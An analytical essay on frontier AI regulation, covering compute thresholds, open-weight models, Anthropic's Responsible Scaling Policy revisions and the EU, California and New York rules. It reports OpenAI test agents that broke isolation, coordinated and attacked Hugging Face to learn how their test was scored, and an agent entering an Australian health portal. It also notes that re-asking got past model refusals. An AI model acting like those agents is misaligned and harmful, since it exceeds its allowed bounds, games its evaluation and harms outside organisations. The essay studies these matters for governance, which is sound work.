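Part of the difficulty is that progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains it measured to two changes, the move to the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The gains also depend on how much compute a developer uses. If future progress comes in similar jumps, a threshold could work well for years and then become outdated within months.

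The problem is visible in existing models even without an agreed rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines results from many tests into one score of a model's ability and publishes it alongside estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score | Threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | EU |
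| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | EU |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | EU and US states |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | EU |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | None |

Twenty-one months after GPT-4, the Chinese company DeepSeek got a higher score with V3, which it trained with less than a sixth of the compute. That implies efficiency improved nearly 3× a year, or somewhat more because V3 is also the better model. V3.2 scores one point below Grok 4, which used roughly 120 times as much compute if Epoch's guess is right. V3.2 is also clearly ahead of GPT-4 but falls below the EU's compute threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. If Epoch's figure is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was below the threshold that California chose a month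 later.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that falling below the threshold does not make a model safe. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it at the time and so were outside the rule, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the hospital example, a model outside the rule and without a filter would allow 0.6 successful attacks a year, 30 times the tolerance.

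A fixed compute threshold may also cover more and more ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, including two above 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶, with wide margins of error.

A compute threshold can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. If lawmakers use it to identify models with a certain dangerous ability, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If they use it to identify the few most advanced models, they have to raise it, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5× a year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ to keep identifying only the most advanced models. To keep identifying models with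 the dangerous ability, it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ if efficiency improves 3× a year, which is more than 200 times lower.

European lawmakers expected the threshold to need changes. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that the Commission should adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve, and add tests of model capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, so DeepSeek is not automatically exempt. California likewise requires a yearly report on its thresholds, starting in 2027. But these powers to update thresholds may go unused. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to changing a threshold dating from 2023, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. If efficiency improved by 3× a year, a result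 that took 10²⁵ operations when lawmakers chose the figure needed only about 6 × 10²³ by April 2026.

People also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought raising the EU's threshold would fit the bloc's efforts to simplify its digital rules, while lowering it would reflect what DeepSeek had achieved with less compute.

Lowering the training compute threshold has limits. *The Closing Window* warns that if efficiency keeps improving, people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for a government to monitor. Adjusting the threshold also can't account for improvements after training. A finished model can do better if it uses more computing power on each answer, as in the Lyptus result for GPT-5.3 Codex.

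### Other suppliers catch up

In the hospital example, half of the blocked users found another model with no filter. How realistic this is depends largely on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, improve its filters and ban people. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that these measures do not work once the weights are public, because people can run copies on private systems and remove safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

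Epoch estimated that open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because an open model counts as caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons when Epoch recalculates the scores from random samples of the results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

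Hacking results are similar. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that puts the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

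The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve results on the public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it cautions that the private tests may run on outside hosting services that make open models look worse than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

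Even if the lag is closer to a year than to four months, it is short compared with how long most laws last. Suppose a comparable open model appears six months after a closed one, and a fixed rule keeps the closed model's filter in place for two years. For the last 18 months, anyone the filter blocks can use the open model instead. The open model may also be cheaper. AISI calculated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

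The filter is still useful. In the example, it prevents 0.21 attacks a year, more than ten times the regulator's tolerance. Some people will lack the skill or equipment to run an open model, and each new closed model is ahead of the open ones for a while. AISI values this lead because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The lead may sometimes be too short. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

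As open models catch up, the filter therefore achieves less, though it can still be worth having. A rule that applies only to closed models can be strict and well enforced while a growing share of the risk comes from models it does not cover. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but apparently does not cover open ones. Extending the rule to open models is difficult because a duty to filter requests has little effect once people run the model on their own machines, so a regulator has to act before release. The regulator would also have to consider what defenders would lose, since Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in in July 2026.

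A developer can cite the existence of open models as a reason to drop its own safeguards, and some company policies have marginal-risk clauses that allow this. Such an argument needs evidence of how many blocked users would switch to an open model. If only a tenth would, the filter in the calculation prevents 0.38 attacks a year instead of 0.21.

### Harm comes by a route the safeguards did not target

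The attackers in the Hugging Face break-in were AI agents from OpenAI. METR's independent investigation, reported in August 2026, found that the agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The hospital calculation does not include this. Its 20 attempts a year are by people who ask a model for help, and the filter reads their requests. During the break-in, no outside user asked for anything harmful. Even a filter that blocked every malicious user would not have changed the number of such incidents, and a developer that used this calculation to report its residual risk would have left out the harm that happened.

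The main safeguards in Anthropic's ASL-3 standards had the same gap, because they targeted misuse and theft rather than an agent attacking another company. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems may not slow such an agent down much, because the agent can do damage elsewhere without taking its own weights with it. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of a High model also leave a gap during testing, since they only have to be ready before deployment.

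Regulators had partly anticipated the danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that California's 2025 law requires large developers to cover extensive internal use in their safety frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York will require similar summaries, due quarterly under the state's current guidance. These duties can cover a new threat that no list of safeguards mentions, but only if the developer thinks of it when writing the assessment.

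California's rules on reporting incidents are narrower. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, a developer has to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or an actual catastrophe, or if a model's deceptive behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By their account, a developer would probably not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody unless the agents had also been deceptive. The state could then miss near-accidents that would show a regulator where the required safeguards no longer match the risk.

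From 2 August 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face became known, the European Commission could demand access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Bertuzzi had already written in April that the rules would become enforceable in August, so these stronger powers were not a response to the attack. The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff, a small team to look for unexpected routes to harm at every frontier developer.

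Australia did change course because of an incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, a government review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them. One was to consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour by models and hacking by agents within set deadlines. Another was to explore legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, since a company may stay silent if its report could become evidence against it.

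On 10 November 2026, the day it published those recommendations, the government announced that it would make safety and security protections compulsory for frontier developers operating in Australia. The plan includes independent evaluations, rapid notification of incidents, and security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which would apply to a model being tested. Developers would also have to follow updated rules as the technology changes.

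These cases are good evidence that an agent can cause harm while its developer is complying with rules about misuse and theft. We can't infer much from them about the likelihood of a catastrophe, because a break-in at a company or a statistics portal is far less serious than mass deaths. Australia will also have to decide whom its rules cover. Piper Alderman lists compute, model capability and revenue among the possible tests, and the government has not yet chosen one. If it copies the compute threshold from California and New York, the new duties will apply to developers of the largest models but may not cover developers of more efficient models whose agents can do the same damage.

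## How compliance work departs from the purpose of a requirement

In the hospital example, the developer did everything the rule required, but the risk grew because of events outside the company. A developer's own compliance work can also depart from the purpose of a requirement. Employees have to decide what the words mean, which tasks to do first, whether a model has reached a threshold, and what to do about a demand they cannot meet. Any of these decisions can satisfy the text but do less about the risk than intended.

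Nearly all the public evidence on this concerns Anthropic, and most of it comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky started advising on the previous policy about a year after Anthropic adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and then led the effort to replace it. He saw the problems firsthand, but he also had a reason to emphasize them, since they were his case for the new policy.

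### A vague word gets a narrow meaning

Before Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025, it was unclear which of its employees the standard had to protect against. In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", but it is hard to tell whether "most" covered an engineer who works with the weights every day.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff also disagreed about whom the standard covered. Some believed the company was trying to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the standard didn't cover such people. Karnofsky considers stopping them unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower standard even without the limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which was a main focus of the security work.

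The May amendment removed the requirement that Anthropic guard against "sophisticated" insiders, but it defined the word by a person's access rather than their skill. The definition covers a junior engineer who can request an hour's access but not a brilliant hacker in the accounts department.

Anthropic described this as "a minor revision" in its log of policy changes. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees can request access, which the policy doesn't specify. In a company of 1,000, the standard still covers nearly everyone if 30 people can request access, but it leaves out half the staff if 500 can. The change may also affect protection against attackers who remained in scope. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so defences that are weak against privileged employees can also be weak against criminals.

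Anthropic made this change openly and explained it, so it was an amendment rather than a reinterpretation. The clearer case of reinterpretation came later that year, when Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order such a team to copy the weights from a machine in the company's own building, because a machine is very hard to protect from people with physical access to it.

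Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment it uses. Karnofsky replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. His answer holds only if a cloud provider's employees count as "insiders". Habryka had asked several people, and all of them took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition that he thought supported his reading, and he doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. He had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with that authorisation. Even after asking colleagues, he could not find out why the text refers more broadly to access to *systems that process*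 the weights.

Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6%, which he did not consider enormous, and he did not call Anthropic's choice of hosts especially reckless. He cared more about whether the policy constrained Anthropic at all. Under version 2.2, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant, so the company could choose a narrow reading that benefited it. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

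An interpretation that suits the company sometimes matches an earlier version of the requirement. Readers of version 3.0 asked whether its threshold for AI research meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic answered in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress, which is probably harder to double because progress also depends on computing power, and that does not automatically increase when researchers become more productive. The answer was consistent with version 2.2, which had already defined its equivalent threshold by the growth in effective compute.

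Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) helps explain why different working meanings can survive inside an organisation for years. Snook studied a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He found that each unit had gradually adapted the common rules to its own work for reasons that made sense locally, a process he called *practical drift*. This did little visible harm until the units had to rely on one another, and each assumed that the others still followed the original rules.

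Something similar could happen with ASL-3. A research manager who believes the standard stops insiders may see no reason to check which of his staff can access the weights, even though the security team, working from the narrower meaning, has built no protection against insiders. There is no public evidence that this has led to a theft. Unlike in Snook's case, where practice moved away from a text that stayed the same, Anthropic changed its text in May 2025, which at least made the narrower meaning visible.

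### The measured task crowds out other work

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. *Goodhart's law* is usually stated more broadly, as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a school is judged by its exam results, its teachers may teach exam technique, which makes the results a worse measure of what the pupils know.

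Compliance work can depart from the purpose of a requirement without any cheating. For example, a hypothetical security team has time for one project this year. It can either limit how fast data leaves the company or close old accounts and update neglected software. The table gives the chance of each of three kinds of incident in a year.

| Incident | Now | With the data limit | With the accounts and software fixed |
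|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Sabotage of a training run | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Theft of customer data | 10% | 10% | 5% |

A standard that requires protection only against theft of the weights favours the data limit. If all three incidents are equally harmful, the limit is the wrong choice, because it removes three percentage points of risk and the duller work removes eight. The limit is the better project only if theft of the weights is more than 3.5 times as harmful as either of the other incidents. It may well be, but the team can comply with the standard without considering the question.

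Karnofsky gives a similar account of ASL-3 security, in which the policy led to a concerted effort that concentrated on a few measures, above all the data limit. He thinks it was good that Anthropic expanded its security staff and that the data limit was a reasonable bet, but he worries that what he calls the "unsexy" side of security got too little attention. He accepts some of the blame because he had encouraged people to concentrate on the weights. He raises a similar question about the filters against weapons advice, where Anthropic could have aimed for moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many subjects instead of strong resistance on a few.

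In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call this problem *means–ends decoupling*. An organisation carries out a policy faithfully, although the policy does little for the goal. They distinguish this from adopting a policy and ignoring it, and they expect it to become more common as outsiders demand more proof that organisations do what they promise. An inspector at Anthropic would find a working data limit and have no reason to ask which software updates had been postponed for it.

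There is little evidence that ordinary security suffered. Karnofsky presents this as a worry and does not name an improvement that came late or an attack that succeeded as a result. Without the policy, the same engineers might have worked on new products instead of doing either job.

Karnofsky uses "goodharting" for a more deliberate problem. People who have to carry out a safety measure they think is unreasonable may work hard to comply with its wording while forgetting its purpose. He mentions this as a danger but gives no example. The closest documented case is the three-month testing schedule in version 1.0.

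Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy lists several lapses. Staff finished one round of tests three days late and used the extra time to bring out more of the model's abilities, which broke the letter of the rule but served its purpose. In other tests, they left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Those omissions matter far more than the delay because they can make a model look less capable than it is, but an inspector who checked only deadlines would have missed them. Anthropic reported the lapses itself and judged that they all posed minimal risk.

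### A costly threshold puts pressure on the verdict

Anthropic expected two thresholds in version 2.2, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, to require protection against state attackers. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. He believed Anthropic could provide that protection in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same. A finding that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good.

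A little arithmetic shows how such a cost can affect a judgement. Suppose a company loses *C* if it declares a crossing that has not happened, and *L* if it misses one that has. If the chance of a crossing is *p*, declaring it is cheaper for the company on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

When the two losses are equal, the company does best to declare a crossing once the chance exceeds 50%. If a false alarm means a long pause, and the loss from that pause is nine times the loss from a missed crossing, the company does best to wait until it is 90% sure. *L* includes only the company's own loss from a missed crossing. Most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people, which makes *L* smaller and raises the required certainty further.

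The policy required almost the opposite, because Anthropic had to show that a model was below the line. If that means showing that the chance of the model crossing the line is below 10%, the rule conflicts with the company's interest whenever the chance is between 10% and 90%. Karnofsky expects models to stay for a long time in a "grey zone" where the company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

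The burden of a requirement can influence test results even if nobody lies. Testers choose which tasks to use, how long to try to get the best performance out of a model, and how to interpret mixed results, and each choice has several defensible answers. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities in question and that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

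His admission of pressure deserves some weight because it is awkward for his employer and he was close enough to the decisions to know about it. His view that the decisions were reasonable also deserves some weight, but it is less reliable because he worked under the same pressure. The yearly outside review in version 2.2 could not have settled whether they were reasonable, since it covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

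Anthropic decided the other way in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. This is evidence that the company could decide against its short-term interest. But it had spent months preparing those protections, so *C* was fairly small. The case is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the same uncertain results had meant a pause of several years.

Developers may feel less pressure to judge a model below a threshold if they must do much of the required work either way. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A crossing would have required Anthropic to make a written case that the risks from a misaligned model were acceptable. But Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every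 model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore had less to gain from deciding that the model had not crossed.

### A requirement that nobody expects to meet

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it abandoned the commitment to reach state-level security on its own.

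Karnofsky says the policy included such a demanding requirement because its designers, himself among them, had asked which safeguards would make the risk low, not which ones a company could build in time. He already thought companies would be unable to protect weights from state attackers if powerful AI came soon. But he assumed they would object to anything impossible, and he thought it was useful to agree on what was desirable and work out the rest later. He did not foresee that people would treat the requirements as firm promises that were very hard to revise.

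According to Karnofsky, the requirement also did little to motivate staff, and preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste money and effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Anthropic also fell behind on writing the standard, which it had promised to define before training an ASL-3 model. In March 2025, it dropped the commitment to have the next level's tests ready by then, because it no longer thought that dangerous abilities came in neat levels. When it released Opus 4 two months later, its policy contained the thresholds for ASL-4 but not the safeguards. A freelance journalist's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, drew attention to the broken promise. According to a correction to the article, Anthropic's page of past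 policy versions did not highlight the change, but a document linked from that page showed it.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that organisations often adopt formal rules and departments because the public, investors and governments expect them. When these conflict with daily work, the organisation keeps the two separate and discourages close inspection. By that theory, a developer would keep state-level security in its policy without changing its practice. Karnofsky similarly expects that a safety commitment made only to look good would have little effect, and that the company would drop it once it became expensive.

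Anthropic rewrote the text instead. In version 3.0, it moved the demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own plans. This is more honest than keeping a rule that nobody intends to follow, but it came late for people who had relied on the old text. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Habryka recalled people telling him that China stealing the weights of powerful American models could not be a serious problem, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He said he had repeatedly warned that the company would loosen the requirement before having to meet it, and that its employees had dismissed the warning.

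### Whether the requirement was wrong or only expensive

A less forgiving reading of this history is that the commitment was sound, and Anthropic changed it because it did not want to accept the consequences of keeping it. The company could have complied with the old policy by not building a model until it could protect it. Version 2.2 even committed Anthropic to prepare for this by rehearsing a pause in training and warning staff that one might happen. On this reading, the pressure on threshold decisions does not show that the threshold was bad either, because any rule that can cost a company money gives it a reason to claim that the rule does not apply.

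Karnofsky's own account supports part of this. He names a pause as a way to comply but rejects it because he thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down alone. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state hackers, and he regards the new policy as a meaningful breach of a promise.

Karnofsky answers that a pause by one company would do little for safety. He believes some competitors not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist if its evidence was still in the grey zone. He also points to the old policy's escape clause, which applied if competitors were less careful. Habryka agrees that state-level security was not a realistic goal. He never thought it was, and he expected Anthropic would have to ruin itself or change the text. He complains that employees had assured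 him otherwise.

The events fit both readings, since a company would rewrite a commitment before having to meet it whether the commitment was unwise or the company was unwilling to keep it. Choosing between them would require knowing what state-level security would have cost, how long the pause would have lasted and what competitors would have done. Karnofsky's essay gives opinions on these questions but no estimates. It is also one advocate's account of one company, so it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

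If Karnofsky is right, a new standard should set goals that a company can reach with effort. If his critics are right, a company that chooses its own reachable goals will choose what it was willing to do anyway, so someone else should control what the standard says. A law that required state-level security from every frontier developer would remove much of Karnofsky's objection about competitors, at least in the countries it covered, but it would not make the security easier to build.

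## How a risk-adaptive standard derives safeguards from a threat assessment

In the hospital example, a compulsory filter left hospitals facing nine times the risk that the regulator had decided to tolerate. Suppose the regulator replaces the filter rule with a risk-adaptive one. The developer must keep successful attacks made with its model to 0.02 a year or fewer, and show how it knows it has met that limit. The new rule doesn't mention a filter, so the developer works out which safeguards it needs through a cycle of seven steps, which it starts again when something important changes.

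| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| List threat models | Past attacks, expert advice, the model's known abilities | "Someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers" | The developer's risk staff |
| Estimate likelihood and harm | Test results, usage logs, crime statistics | 20 attempts a year, each with a 3% chance of success if the model helps | The risk staff |
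| Compare with the tolerance | The estimate and the limit of 0.02 | 0.6 attacks a year without safeguards, 30 times the limit | The regulator sets the limit and the developer does the sum |
| Choose safeguards | Possible measures and their costs | A filter, a limit on access, or both | The developer's executives |
| Check that they work | Attacks by hired testers | The share of attempts that the safeguards stop | Testers measure it and executives approve the release |
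| Watch for change | Logs, incidents, new jailbreaks, rival models | A warning that an estimate is out of date | The monitoring staff |
| Reassess | The warning and any new evidence | New estimates and perhaps new safeguards | The executives, or the regulator if the law allows it |

In practice, developers usually both set the tolerance and choose the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

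### Several ways to meet one limit

The developer can meet the limit with the filter alone if the filter blocks 96.7% of attempts instead of 70%.

If the developer cannot build such a filter, it can keep the old one and restrict access until only about 2.2 attempts a year reach the model, because 2.2 × 3% × 30% is also about 0.02. For instance, it could offer the model's hacking abilities only to security firms whose identity it has checked. It could also combine a stricter filter with an access limit, halving the attempts to 10 a year and blocking 93.3% of them. The regulator has no reason to prefer one of these options, but the developer's customers do, because a stricter filter refuses more harmless requests, while an access limit shuts out small security firms that cannot pass the checks.

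The required block rate is only as accurate as the 3% estimate. A filter that blocks 90% is enough if the true chance of success is 1%, but it has to block 98.9% if the chance is 9%. A careful developer would therefore aim to block more than the 96.7% that the estimate implies.

The developer also has to measure what share of attempts its filter blocks. If testers make 89 attempts and the filter stops every one, the developer can be 95% confident that it blocks at least 96.7% of attempts like those, because a filter that blocks exactly 96.7% would stop all 89 only about one time in 20. If one attempt gets through, the testers need about 140 attempts in total to support the same claim with the same confidence. When real attackers are more inventive than the testers, the measured figure is too high, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the error.

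The developer can also use the calculation to decide what its staff should monitor and at what levels to raise an alarm. Suppose it installs a filter that blocks 98% of attempts, which brings the risk down to 0.012 attacks a year. If nothing else changes, the risk stays within the limit until attempts rise above 33 a year or the chance of success rises above 5%.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that follows this cycle closely. The AI Act requires every developer of a model with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it does this.

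The Code fixes part of the list of threats. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The hospital attack would be one scenario under cyberattacks.

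To analyse a risk, a signatory gathers information from outside the model, tests the model, works through the scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words. OpenAI, for example, explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* how it follows both the Code and California's law. Besides tests, the company draws on literature reviews, market analyses, talks with experts, experience with its other models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

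The signatory then must decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies in advance. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. In the hospital example, a developer might define a tier as "can take over a small undefended network without human help" and explain which safeguards make the risk acceptable once a model reaches that tier.

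If the risk is acceptable, the signatory may continue developing or selling the model. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, then reassess the risk. The Code suggests safeguards, such as filtering inputs and outputs or releasing a model to a few users first, but leaves the choice to the signatory. The signatory also names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and chooses its security measures based on that.

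Before release, the signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report with its assessment and its reasons for going ahead. It must update the report when it has grounds to believe those reasons no longer hold, which may happen after more training, new tools, extra computing power for each answer, a serious incident or evidence that earlier tests were misleading. If the signatory is planning the change itself, it must update the report first. A signatory that removed a filter in spring and gave its model new tools in summer without a new estimate would break this rule. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.

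The Code therefore specifies which questions a developer must answer and four of the threats it must assess, but largely lets the developer decide how much risk to accept. Two signatories could follow every step and still accept different amounts of risk. The AI Office can question their criteria, but its small staff would have to understand each company's tests well enough to do so.

### California and New York

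California's Senate Bill 53 goes less far. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which thresholds it uses, what safeguards follow from the results, and how it checks that those safeguards are adequate before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of the weights, the response to incidents, and the developer's rules for updating the framework. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how much risk is too much.

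Suppose the developer in the hospital example publishes a framework that promises a filter with a 97% block rate, and then runs the old one at 70%. It has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Had it promised only 70%, it would have complied with the same filter and the same risk. (An attack on one hospital would also probably fall short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, so the framework might not have to mention it at all.)

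The law does give outsiders some information they can use to judge developers. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It must review its framework every year. It can weaken the promises in that framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

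New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has nearly the same core duties as California's law. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was one limit that developers could not write for themselves. The amended law leaves that ban out. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court could have applied it to a developer whose own framework was too lax.

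These laws look like company policies because they drew on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves as a foundation for both states' laws and the EU AI Act. As a result, one document can serve several purposes. OpenAI (2026) presents its Frontier Governance Framework as a public explanation of how its practices fit the California and EU rules, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with the law.

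### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic no longer specifies safeguards for future models in detail, because it found lists of controls "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

The policy keeps capability thresholds but lists two sets of measures for each one. In the table below, the first set is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, a standard it doesn't promise to meet alone.

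| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to harm | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
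| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Publish the evidence on its models, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Finish ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour systematically | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the developer's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

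Anthropic's thresholds have changed since February. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons covered models that significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that a well-resourced team could use instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic judges whether the team would need the specialist by assuming a world with only the AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline much like OpenAI's choice of 2021.

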